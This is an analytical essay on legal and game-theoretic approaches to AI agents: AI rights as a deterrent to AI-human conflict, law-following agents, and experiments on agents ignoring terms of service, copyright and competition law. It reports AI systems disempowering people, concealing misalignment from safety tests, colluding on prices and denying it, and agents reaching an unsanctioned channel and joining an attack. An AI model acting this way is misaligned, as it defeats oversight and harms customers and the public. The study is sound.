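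Even when trade is valuable enough, the game is an assurance game, so mutual attack is still an equilibrium. Suppose each side thinks the other might attack first.

| Value of continued peaceful trade to each side | Trading is better only if the chance of an attack is below |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 83% |

In the first row, trade is worth just enough to be the more profitable choice in Salib and Goldstein's model, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack is enough to reverse that. They expect trade to be worth far more in the long run, which would make peace much more robust.

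They also argue that law can help people and AI systems trust each other. Granting rights before AI systems are dangerous would show that people intend to trade, and the signal would be believable because people would be giving up value from a weak AI's work that they could have kept. This is close to McAdams's view of law as a way to change expectations, except that here sending the signal requires a sacrifice.

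### Would a much stronger AI still need the trade?

A person or an AI system can gain from trading with someone who is worse at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty takes twice as long, but Alice pays her $300 to do it because doing it herself would cost Alice $500 in lost fees. Economists call this comparative advantage. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay people to look after its servers, so that it could use all its computing power for its own goals.

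Whether contracts and property rights can keep AI systems and people cooperating depends on what the AI is short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, but they do need energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to let people "starve in the dark".

Comparative advantage also shows only that an AI could gain something by trading with people. It doesn't show that the AI would gain more from trade than from conquest, or that it would have a reason to pay people for their work. An AI that had defeated people might force them to maintain its servers. Salib and Goldstein assume that war would kill the workers, but they define an attack as disempowering or destroying the other side, and disempowered people could still work.

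They also point out that war destroys resources. Suppose it would destroy 20 per cent of them and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each could then expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any peace that gave each of them more than that. The other two rows of the table extend this example to a stronger AI.

| AI's chance of winning | Resources destroyed | AI's expected share from war | Most that people could keep in peace |
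|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 28% |
| 99% | 2% | 97% | 3% |

In every row, some peaceful division is better than war for both sides, but the terms become much worse for people as the AI gets stronger. Contract and property rights alone do not produce this division, because they leave existing property with its owners. If people owned nearly everything, an AI that could expect 72 per cent from a war would need very large gains from trade to prefer peace.

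Salib and Goldstein propose ensuring that AI systems would have much to lose from a war with people. People could build a shutdown system that works some of the time, or a system that would cripple advanced chip production if humans were about to lose. Salib and Goldstein concede that granting rights would not restrain an AI that could win with trivial losses and had no use for human labour.

### Who would enforce the contracts?

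Ordinary courts would enforce contracts and property rights against AI systems as long as the stakes were small. A court could punish an AI by taking its property or its right to trade with its customers. Salib and Goldstein think the threat of such losses would let the law regulate an AI directly, because a system that already expects to be shut down has nothing to lose by breaking a rule. But a court can enforce a judgment only against an AI that would rather pay than fight, so the threat of punishment, like peace between AIs and people, depends on the gains from trade.

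The AI would also have to trust courts run by people. Salib and Goldstein point to foreign companies and immigrants, who can't vote in many elections but can still rely on American courts to enforce their contracts. Governments rarely tax them so heavily that these rights become worthless, because the country would lose the benefit of their trade. The comparison is reasonable, though foreign companies often have their own governments to complain on their behalf.

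Treating "people" as a single player overlooks how AI companies' interests differ from everyone else's. The company that owns an AI would have to give up its claim to the AI's work, while most of the benefit of peace would go to others, so it would have good reason to oppose these rights even if people as a whole gained from them. Salib and Goldstein agree that companies are unlikely to grant such rights voluntarily, and see this as a reason to change the law. AI systems may not be a single player either. If they have different goals, one could attack while the others were trading peacefully.

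### Could the rights themselves make AI too powerful?

An AI with property could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that in their model conflict is practically certain without rights, so granting rights can't make conflict more likely. Granting them could make matters worse only by delaying the conflict until the AI was too strong to resist.

How reassuring this is depends on how likely war is if AI systems have no rights. Suppose people would have an even chance of winning a war fought today. If war is certain without rights, people lose half the time, so granting rights improves their chances as long as the risk of a later, unwinnable war is below 50 per cent. If the chance of war without rights is only 20 per cent, people lose 10 per cent of the time, so the risk from granting rights must be below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks developers will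 probably keep control of their systems could therefore accept the game theory and still reject the proposal.

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight or investing in weapons, and require them to report how they use computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI gain power, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems rights to privacy, self-improvement or reproduction, because an AI can copy itself as easily as it can copy a file.

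Salib and Goldstein see little danger in granting AI systems rights too early, because they expect people would unite to take the rights away if AI systems did something frightening. But this makes the promise of rights less credible, since an AI that could lose its rights because of what a different AI did has less reason to count on years of peaceful trade. Early rights could also hurt AI systems, which sometimes make foolish bargains. In one case Salib and Goldstein cite, a customer talked a chatbot into an 80 per cent discount on an £8,000 order.

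### The case against legal personhood

In an address to AI scientists on October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned against giving AI agents legal personhood or rights. According to AFPBB News' *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (2026), he said that the people who develop these agents should clearly bear responsibility for what the agents do. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* covers the same address.

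Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and features of the environment, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024. Such laws are an obstacle to Salib and Goldstein's proposal, but AI agents acting for people or firms could still make contracts with each other, because those people or firms can be the legal parties.

Salib and Goldstein's argument does not depend on AI systems being conscious or resembling people. Companies can own property and sue without being human. A concern that is harder to answer is that these rights could help developers avoid responsibility. Salib and Goldstein argue that laws designed to hold people accountable will fail once AI systems operate without human oversight. But a right to keep its earnings and choose its own work would make an AI more independent of its developer, and a developer with less control could more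 easily argue that it was not to blame.

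## Does it help if AI agents are built to obey the law?

An AI agent that refused to break the law would protect people whom its principal was willing to harm, and it would make its principal's promises easier to believe. It would follow the rules even when breaking them was advantageous, which is when sanctions and contracts fail to restrain an agent. But such an agent is hard to build. Current agents often ignore legal limits unless somebody points them out, and developers can't be sure that training will give an agent a lasting disposition to obey.

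### Loyalty within the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when their principals order them to. A law-following AI is otherwise loyal to its principal. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but breaks the law whenever that serves its principal.

Henchmen and law-following agents often behave alike. A sensible drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop could ruin the delivery, and a henchman would reason the same way. But suppose a crime is worth 10 to the principal and the penalty is 100. A henchman commits the crime if the chance of getting caught is below 10 per cent, while a law-following agent refuses whatever the chance is. Henchmen may also be harder to catch than human accomplices, because they have no reason to testify against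 their principal in return for a lighter sentence, and the principal may be able to erase their memories.

O'Keefe and colleagues would give agents legal duties without necessarily giving them rights. They care most that agents obey central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, and don't insist that agents obey every law. They think the case for these duties is strongest for agents that exercise government power. In one scenario, a president orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election opponent, and the agents hack the candidate's campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A human soldier would have a legal duty to disobey that order. Liability offers weak protection against such abuses, because legal immunities often shield governments and their officials from lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require a government to show that an agent follows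 the law before deploying it.

Private buyers may prefer henchmen, which obey illegal orders, because an agent that refuses such orders does less for them. To discourage this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest fines, a right to cancel contracts that a henchman induced someone to sign, and government agents that deal only with agents certified as law-following. But even a selfish principal may have a reason to want an agent that can refuse its orders.

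### A promise that a rival can believe

Cullen O'Keefe explained this reason in an earlier post, *Law-Following AI 3* (2022). He imagined two leading firms, X and Y, that want to avoid racing each other to build artificial general intelligence. They consider agreeing to adopt the same safety measures and split the eventual profits. But X worries that Y will win and tell its agent to maximise the value of Y's shares. That agent could create another one that earns money in secret and sends it directly to Y's shareholders, so that X can't find any profits to claim. It could also corrupt the court that hears X's complaint. Because X expects this, it doesn't sign the agreement.

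Suppose, for example, that the winner earns 100 if both firms take care. A firm that races while the other takes care is sure to win, but earns only 80 because of its haste. If both race, the winner earns 60. When both do the same thing, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives the average payoffs of X and Y.

| | The winner keeps everything | The winner hands over half |
|---|---|---|
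| **Both take care** | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| **X races, Y takes care** | 80, 0 | 40, 40 |
| **Both race** | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |

If the winner keeps everything, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and get 30 each. If the winner is certain to share, a firm does better by taking care whatever its rival does. It gets 50 instead of 40 if the rival is also careful, and 40 instead of 30 if the rival races. A believable promise to share is therefore enough to make both firms take care, without a penalty for racing.

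Let *q* be the chance that the winner shares, whichever firm wins. A firm that races against a careful rival averages 80 − 40*q*, which is less than 50 only if *q* is above 0.75. *q* is close to zero if the agents are henchmen, because a winner that can hide the money keeps 100 instead of 50, and close to 1 if the agents refuse to hide it.

A firm can't achieve this alone. Suppose each firm can see which kind of agent the other has.

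| | Y has law-following agents | Y has henchmen |
|---|---|---|
| **X has law-following agents** | 50, 50 | 15, 45 |
| **X has henchmen** | 45, 15 | 30, 30 |

If only X has law-following agents, both firms race. X shares its profit if it wins and gets nothing if it loses. This is an assurance game, in which each firm wants law-following agents only if the other has them too.

### What the promise needs

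The firms must also be able to check each other's agents. Otherwise X could secretly install henchmen while Y trusted X and took care. X would then race, win and keep 80, instead of the 50 it would get by honouring the agreement. O'Keefe's draft agreement therefore lets a neutral third party inspect each firm's agents and how the firm developed them, while keeping trade secrets confidential.

Inspection doesn't have to be perfect. If X's own agents are sure to share and Y takes care, X averages 25 + 25*q* by taking care and 40 by racing, where *q* is now the chance that Y would share. So X needs to be only 60 per cent sure that Y would share. Suppose X at first thinks Y is equally likely to have law-following agents or henchmen, and the inspectors approve all law-following agents but also half of all henchmen. If they approve Y's agents, X's confidence rises to two thirds, which is above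 the 60 per cent it needs.

The error rate could be much higher if a firm trained its AI henchmen to pass the tests. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, cite evidence that AI systems can recognise safety tests and sometimes conceal their misalignment. Inspectors also need to see how an agent works, not just what it produces. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) points out that testing only outputs misses failures to act, such as skipping encryption or not checking that someone has given consent.

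Both firms must also accept the law that governs the agreement. O'Keefe's draft tells the agents to treat the agreement as binding and to resolve any ambiguity in favour of more constraint. It also bars each firm from using AI against the other in court unless both have equal access to it. O'Keefe sets antitrust law aside in the example, but a law-following agent would have to consider it, and might refuse to carry out a profit-sharing deal between competitors if the deal was illegal.

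Finally, the law must be one that neither side can change alone. Firms can't change contract law, but governments can change their own statutes. If X and Y were countries, X could repeal the statute that made its agents share, and the agents could then keep the money without breaking X's law. To prevent this, the agents would have to treat the treaty itself as law and accept changes to it only if both countries agreed.

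The power to interpret law raises the same problem within a country. The US president can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch, so a president might be able to reinterpret a law to permit something that government AI agents would otherwise refuse to do. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require agents to resist this. They also worry that a single judge's ruling might change the behavior of every law-following agent at once, and suggest giving such cases to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country.

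### Rules, evidence and competence

Researchers disagree about how an agent should use law. Suppose an AI agent chooses suppliers for a retailer. One small supplier has won a court judgment against the retailer for unpaid bills and wants to be paid before it delivers again. The supplier depends on the retailer's business, so the agent could probably get away with not paying.

John Nay's *Law Informs Code* (2023) treats law as information about what people value. Nay calls it "the most democratic encapsulation of the attitudes, norms and values of the governed" (quoted by O'Keefe and colleagues), though he accepts that it also reflects political power. From laws about debt, the retailer's agent might learn that people expect large buyers to pay small suppliers, and apply this even where no court has ruled. But an agent that treats law only as evidence might decide that people would prefer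 it to break the law in a particular case. Its principal's rivals would have less reason to trust it than an agent that refused to break the law.

Kolt and colleagues define legal alignment more broadly, as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. An agent that followed the content of legal rules would pay the judgment. An agent could also use lawyers' methods of interpretation to apply a vague instruction from its developer, such as "uphold fairness". And developers could borrow legal structures such as agency law, which sometimes requires an agent to ask its principal for clarification and limits what it may delegate. Only the first approach makes an agent obey the law, since an agent could also use legal methods to interpret bad instructions. Kolt and colleagues present legal alignment as a minimum that other kinds of alignment should build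 on.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield and her co-authors argue that fixed rules don't account for changing norms, and that even good laws leave gaps. For example, the law may not settle how soon the retailer has to pay, or whether its agent should drop a supplier that a lower court has found guilty of not paying taxes, or one that has only been accused of it on social media. The answers depend on how a particular community would judge the conduct at the time, so agents need normative competence to work them out.

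They also need institutions to consult. The essay proposes "Model Specification Institutions", in which citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would maintain a set of standards and answer agents' questions as they arise. A retailers' association might set one up to help its members' agents resist political pressure over the choice of suppliers.

The essay lists law-following AI among the approaches that treat values as fixed. This is partly unfair, because O'Keefe and colleagues reject hard-coded rules and expect agents to look up the current law and consult lawyers in hard cases. The essay is more persuasive about norms that aren't written in any statute, such as how to treat a supplier whose salesperson insults a racial group.

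However, an agent with only normative competence could be very useful to a criminal. If it could break ten rules without anyone noticing, it would recognise that breaking them was safe. Hadfield and her co-authors therefore add a second requirement, "normative compliance", which means keeping to the community's rules even when nobody would punish a violation. They measure it by how many more punishable acts an agent commits than it would in the community's equilibrium, with later acts counting for less. An agent that broke all ten rules would do badly on this measure even if it was never punished.

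They also want agents to help punish those who break the law, for example by refusing to deal with firms that ignore court orders. If AI agents replaced human trading partners and didn't do this, people and firms would have less reason to obey the law.

### How current agents behave

Tests show that current agents often fail to look for the law and sometimes disregard it when they find it. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) asked six agents to copy the landing pages of popular websites. Of these sites, 1,626 prohibited automated copying in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that specifies what automated programs may access. When the instruction mentioned no rules, Grok complied with 11 per cent of the prohibitions and the other five agents with almost none.

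The table shows how often the agents left the prohibited sites alone in two other conditions: when the instruction included the site's rules and a strong legal warning, and when it told the agent to ignore the rules.

| Agent | Strong legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.6% | 11.7% |
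| Grok 4.20 | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | 13.8% | 1.7% |

Claude was probably reacting to the wording of the request and not to each site's rules, because it also refused 98.5 per cent of the time on 269 sites that didn't prohibit copying. So its 99.7 per cent probably doesn't show that it would resist its principal in order to follow the law. Giving agents the text of the rules worked better than merely telling them to comply. Claude's compliance rose from about 40 to 84 per cent, and its unnecessary refusals fell from 16 to 8 per cent.

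*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested 11 models on choosing images for websites, merchandise and pitch decks. Half of the 200 images were in the public domain and half under copyright, and a lawful choice was always available. The agents could tell the two apart by reading a notice in each file's metadata. When their instructions didn't mention copyright, they chose a copyrighted image about 38 to 50 per cent of the time. Random choice would have given 50 per cent, so copyright had little influence on their choices.

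When the instructions told the models to respect copyright, violations fell to between 10 and 25 per cent. When a user in a hurry told them not to worry about licences, the closed models chose fewer copyrighted images than when nobody mentioned copyright, while all four open-weight models chose more. Hui and colleagues examined 100 of the violations. In about 45, the agent never read the metadata, and in about 25 it read the notice but still used the image, sometimes because it assumed the user had obtained the rights.

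In *ScrapeBench*, 180 human participants complied about as often as the agents but refused permitted requests much more often. In *Copyright-Bench*, people chose copyrighted images about 36 per cent of the time when nobody mentioned copyright, but at most 7 per cent when told to respect it, which no model matched. Like the models, people seem to give little thought to such rules until reminded, but they then follow them more reliably.

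Both tests show that an agent can break the law when nobody has asked it to. However, they concern rules that many people break casually, so they don't show whether an agent would commit extortion if ordered to. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) also tested agents on harmless requests, under EU law, and concluded that current alignment techniques don't make agents legally reliable. It checked only single steps, so it couldn't detect violations that emerge over a longer task.

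### Can developers train agents to obey?

Developers already try to train something like obedience to law. In its published specification, OpenAI tells its models to comply with applicable laws, and in an early version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic told Claude to avoid illegal activity. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-4.5 refused 85 to 99 per cent of requests that broke OpenAI's rules and complied with 71 to 85 per cent of those that didn't.

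Refusing a forbidden request is easier than noticing a legal limit during an ordinary task. In *ScrapeBench*, OpenAI's later model, GPT-5.2, ignored almost every prohibition when nobody mentioned the rules. OpenAI may not have meant to include websites' terms of service when it told its models to obey the law, but Kolt and colleagues also cite research in which AI systems engaged in insider trading, which is plainly illegal.

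Better test scores wouldn't necessarily mean the training had worked. Kolt and colleagues point out that developers have an incentive to game benchmarks. A firm could drill its agents on the cases that X and Y's inspectors use, and score well without making the agents obey the law in general. Kolt and colleagues recommend that human experts also review what agents do, since they may notice problems a benchmark misses.

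O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current alignment methods often fail even in the leading models, and so offer no strong guarantee. They warn that agents may break the law by default, even when a well-meaning principal has told them not to. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, also doubts that developers can build lasting legal compliance into AI agents.

### Unjust, conflicting and vague laws

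A commenter on O'Keefe's 2022 post objected that a law-following AI in the 1940s would have handed Jews over to the Nazis. O'Keefe agreed the problem was difficult and needed more work. He answered partly that agents should follow a defined set of laws, not all of them. In the 2025 article, he and his colleagues add that law need not be an agent's only constraint, and that agents may also reason morally. An agent that refuses illegal orders doesn't have to carry out every legal one, and designers could leave duties such as reporting refugees out of the set of laws it follows.

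But someone has to choose the list, and a tyrannical government would choose one that suited it. Kolt and colleagues base much of their case on laws that come from legitimate, democratic institutions, so their case gives little support for obedience elsewhere. If each agent could decide which laws are unjust, the promise would be less credible, because X would have to worry that Y's agent might decide that sharing the profits was unjust. Narrow exceptions that both firms know in advance would weaken the promise less.

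An AI agent that does only what its principal wants will break even a good law when its principal wants it to. A critic of O'Keefe's first post, *Law-Following AI 1*, argued that an AI that follows human preferences will obey obviously good laws anyway, but that depends on whose preferences it follows. Developers could give the agent their own values instead, but O'Keefe and colleagues think law has more legitimacy, since the public has some say in making it and courts can settle disputes about its meaning.

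Laws also conflict between countries. Kolt and colleagues note that an agent might be subject to the law of several places, including where its servers are, where its developer or user is, and where the people it affects live. If one country requires a company to disclose data and another forbids it, the company can't obey both. The commenter on the 2022 post suggested using international human rights agreements as a common core. O'Keefe replied that a practical first step would be AI that can apply any given legal system, but that governments would still have to decide which one applies. He agreed that principals might otherwise choose the most permissive law. X and Y can avoid some of these conflicts by naming the governing law in their contract, but the people their agents might harm haven't agreed to that choice.

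When a law is vague, an agent could follow its own reading or predict what a court would decide. O'Keefe and colleagues find prediction more appealing, because an agent's own reading might be eccentric. But the prediction must leave out the chance that the agent could bribe a judge or hide evidence, and courts rarely rule on some of the rules that bind governments. Designers must also decide how much legal risk an agent may take. Suppose it considers 100 actions, each with a 10 per cent chance of being illegal. On average, it will break the law ten times if it takes them all and give up 90 lawful actions if it refuses them all. O'Keefe and colleagues think agents should probably be able to take some such risks. Allowing this makes inspection harder, because a henchman can defend a convenient reading of a vague law as an honest one, and O'Keefe and colleagues don't yet know how to tell the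 difference.

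## Could shared rules help AI agents cooperate against people?

Shared rules could help AI agents cooperate against people. Game theory explains how a group can sustain cooperation, but not whether that cooperation is good for anyone else. Buyers can keep a seller honest if they agree on what counts as cheating, can see when it happens, and stop buying from the cheat. Sellers can keep prices high in much the same way, by agreeing on a price, watching for anyone who undercuts it, and punishing that seller by cutting their own prices. Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements, so cartel members have to punish violators themselves, as the buyers do in Hadfield and Weingast's model.

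### A cartel of two

Suppose firms A and B make the same product at a cost of 6 a unit, and the market price is 30 minus the total number of units they sell. Each firm chooses how much to sell without knowing the other's choice. Economists call this Cournot competition, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who described it in 1838.

If B sells 8 units, A earns *q*(16 − *q*) by selling *q* units, which is highest when *q* is 8. The same is true for B, so the Nash equilibrium is for each firm to sell 8. If the firms acted as one, they would maximise *Q*(24 − *Q*), where *Q* is their total sales, by selling 12 units, or 6 each. But if B sells 6, A does best by selling 9.

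| | Units sold by A and B | Price | Profits of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition** | 8, 8 | 14 | 64, 64 |
| **Cartel** | 6, 6 | 18 | 72, 72 |
| **A cheats on the cartel** | 9, 6 | 15 | 81, 54 |

Suppose each firm threatens to return to competition for ever if the other cheats. Keeping to the cartel is at least as good as cheating when

72/(1 − δ) ≥ 81 + 64δ/(1 − δ),

that is, when the discount factor δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. The cartel raises the firms' combined profit by 16 a period and costs their customers 56. The customers pay 4 more for each of the 12 units they still buy, and lose a further 8 in value on the four they no longer buy.

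Cartels are harder to sustain when cheating takes longer to discover or when there are more members. If B needs two periods to notice, A can earn 81 twice, and the threshold for δ rises to 0.73. With five firms and cheating noticed at once, the threshold is 0.64. The members also need to agree on what counts as cheating, since a price may also fall because customers want less. A trade association that publishes every firm's sales could help a cartel identify cheats, as the judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model did for honest merchants.

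For this calculation to hold, each firm only has to expect the other to sell 6 units, and to sell more if cheated. The firms don't have to talk to each other.

### Pricing agents that nobody told to collude

Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning algorithms can learn to charge high prices without being told to, though only after long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether language models would do the same without that training. Two agents set prices over 300 rounds. Each saw both prices and its own sales and profits, and they had no other way to communicate. The researchers instructed them to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation with a competitor or retaliation against one. Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price, meaning the Nash equilibrium of a single round,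 was 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would have charged 1.92.

The researchers tried two versions of the instructions on GPT-4, with 21 runs of each. The first included a warning against actions that would undermine profitability, and the second included a note that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. Agents charged more than the competitive price under both, but the first version led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the first version with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and profits were about 43 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

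The agents also tended to lower their prices after the competitor did. They could have been punishing the other firm, as members of a cartel would, or simply copying it. An experiment by Fish and colleagues provides better evidence. They reset finished games to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged 0.039 more on average. Sentences about undercutting made it charge 0.038 less. Both changes deleted the agent's other notes, so the deletion can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The effects are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices, which suggests that fear of a price war is only part of the explanation.

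Agents can collude as buyers too. In auctions where two agents should have bid an item's full value, agents told that lower bids bring higher profits each kept 11.5 per cent of the value on average, while agents told that higher bids win more often each kept 0.6 per cent. No agent in any of these experiments failed its own firm. Pierucci and colleagues call this kind of harm, from agents that seem well behaved individually, "agentic alignment drift".

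Collusion is easier to prevent when the agents differ in certain ways. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar pricing game with the open model DeepSeek-R1. They made agents more or less patient by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
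| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one running a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of these results fit the theory. A short-sighted agent has more to gain from cheating, and one that can't see its rival's prices can't tell when to punish. The exception is the group of three, which took longer than a pair to settle on a price but then charged more. Five agents might also have colluded if the experiment had run longer.

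These markets are far simpler than real ones, but there is some evidence from real petrol stations. Keppo and colleagues cite research which found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted them.

### Written rules and enforced rules

If agents can sustain a cartel without a court, the law has to break up cooperation instead of supporting it. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper to *Institutional AI*, tested whether the published rules and automatic penalties proposed there could break up a cartel. They used a Cournot market with two firms and two products. In earlier experiments with this kind of market, language-model agents had divided it so that each firm had one product almost to itself.

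In one condition, the agents had no rules. In another, their instructions forbade collusion and market division, but nothing happened to agents that disobeyed. In the third, a program checked the firms' output and market shares against fixed thresholds and showed both firms their standing before every round. It could issue warnings, impose fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and suspend a firm from the market. The 90 runs in each condition used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six combinations.

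| | No rules | Written rules | Enforced public rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average collusion score (0 to 4)** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Average total profit** | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written rules made almost no difference overall, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with them than without them. McAdams's theory suggests this is because a focal point helps people who want to coordinate, but here both firms did better under the outcome the rules prohibited.

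Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. In the cartel of two described above, colluding brings each firm an extra 8 a period, and a fine of 35 per cent of its profit would cost it 25.2. Such a fine would deter collusion if the program detected the collusion at least 32 per cent of the time. In the experiment, however, the program intervened in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. The agents seem to have learned mostly from receiving penalties, rather than avoiding them from the start.

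The score also measures only one kind of collusion. It rises when each firm specialises in one product or dominates the market for it. If two firms cut their output of both products equally, as A and B did, the score would be zero. Enforcement may therefore have pushed some agents towards forms of collusion that the score misses. The 16 per cent fall in total profit suggests that the firms did compete more, but some of the fall may be due to the fines.

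Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, measured prices directly, using the same pricing game as Fish and colleagues and the model DeepSeek-V3.1. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, agents whose instructions put more emphasis on profit averaged 0.57. Warning them that the market was being monitored lowered this to 0.24. Deducting expected damages from their profits, in proportion to past overcharging, lowered it to 0.08, although nobody had told the agents about the deductions and they saw only their smaller profits. Adding a third seller that set its prices at random lowered prices the most, to below the competitive level for that market. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only seven runs of each kind, but both experiments suggest that agents respond more to a change in their profits than to a prohibition.

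### Coordination without any law

AI agents coordinated on a much larger scale in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated through an unsanctioned channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents developed their own norms for dividing up work, though they sometimes came into conflict.

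No law or court organised these agents, so large groups of AI agents can evidently coordinate without either. But the agents shared the aim of passing a test, and one could pass without making another fail. Their situation was closer to that of Hume's two rowers than to that of a cartel, whose members each gain by cheating the others. Some agents did risk failing their own task to help the group, which a purely selfish agent would not do, though at least some of them had little chance of passing anyway. The incident doesn't show that agents working for rival firms could keep cooperating without a way to identify and punish cheats.

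### When AI agents make the law

People wrote the rules that reduced collusion in these experiments. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) considers what would happen if AI agents much more capable than people wrote the rules instead. He expects such agents to be subject to law in practice, since their actions will either comply with it or break it. He also expects them to use law, by making contracts and perhaps going to court, and to help write, interpret and enforce it.

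AI systems have already begun to help write and apply rules. In 2023, a Brazilian city passed a water-meter ordinance that ChatGPT had written, and some American federal judges have used AI to research cases and draft opinions. Anthropic lists several Claude models among the contributors to Claude's constitution and says they often wrote first drafts.

An agent that helps write the rules it must follow has a conflict of interest. Kolt gives the example of an agent that drafts lenient rules on cryptocurrency because it, or other agents, will be trading online. The agents that draft a law and those that interpret it may also run on the same model and so share its biases. They could then favour the same side without communicating, as the pricing agents did.

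Whether people would keep any influence over such a system depends partly on whether it can work without them. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a seller saves 4 by cheating and loses 2.7, in present value, for each buyer who stays away in the next period. If one buyer is a person and the other is an AI agent, neither can deter the seller alone, so the classification institution has to offer both of them something, though it may be very little. If a second AI buyer joins, the seller loses 5.4 when both AI agents stay away, so the institution can ignore every wrong done to the person and its rulings will still be effective.

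The same reasoning applies to officials. Hume's tyrant depended on other people's opinions, but if his police and tax collectors were obedient AI agents, he would need far fewer people to cooperate. Hadfield and Weingast conjecture that no state can rely on force alone, because enforcers and their overseers cost too much. This is less plausible if software can do both jobs cheaply. Kolt points out that companies or authoritarian governments could use AI agents to enforce the law selectively, and that the agents might use this power themselves if people lost control of them.

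People might also become unable to follow the law. Hadfield and Weingast argued that a classification institution has to be stable, open and general because the buyers who enforce its rulings need to predict them. If AI agents are the enforcers, only the agents need to predict the rulings. Kolt worries about rules that change too fast for people to keep up, and court opinions based on reasoning people can't understand. Neither problem would stop AI agents from coordinating on the rulings, as long as the agents could follow them.

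Kolt also worries that AI agents could detect and punish even minor offences. This would make civil disobedience much harder, and people who wanted to challenge a law might be punished before a court could hear them. It would also remove one way that bad rules end. Wax thought oppressive norms change when people are willing to suffer for defying them, and perfect enforcement would make them suffer more.

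None of this shows that AI agents would use their power against people. The model assumes that buyers care only about their own purchases, but agents that cared about people or followed human laws might protect people even without needing their help. For now, people control the computers and electricity that agents run on. Kolt compares AI agents to corporations, which have often shaped the law for their own benefit. But corporations have always needed human workers, who can refuse an order or testify about it, and a company run by AI agents might not need them.

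### Keeping agents apart and people involved

Competition authorities already try to stop sellers from cooperating against their customers, but cartel law mainly targets agreements, and agents that only react to each other's prices may never make one. Fish and colleagues quote a warning by the economist Timo Klein that this kind of collusion may be very difficult to prosecute, because firms may not know what strategy their algorithms have learned. Asking the algorithm may not help, since GPT-4 answered no when the researchers asked whether it would lead a merchant to collude.

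Firms may still have to answer for their agents. Daniel Glad, an official at the US Justice Department, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Authorities can also make collusion harder without proving that anyone agreed to it. The department's case against RealPage, which makes software for setting rents, targeted the sharing of information between competitors. Keppo and colleagues see their result on unequal data as support for the theory behind that case. They also recommend encouraging firms to use different algorithms, and checking whether a merger would give competing sellers the same pricing objectives. Customers need to see prices to compare them, so it makes more sense to stop sellers from sharing confidential data than to hide prices from everyone.

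Limiting communication between agents would help prevent collusion that depends on messages. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models that could communicate in ways besides prices used them to collude. But Fish and colleagues' own agents colluded using only prices, which every market needs, and OpenAI's agents found a channel they were not supposed to have. Such limits would also prevent useful cooperation, such as the agreements that Huang and colleagues' models mostly kept without enforcement.

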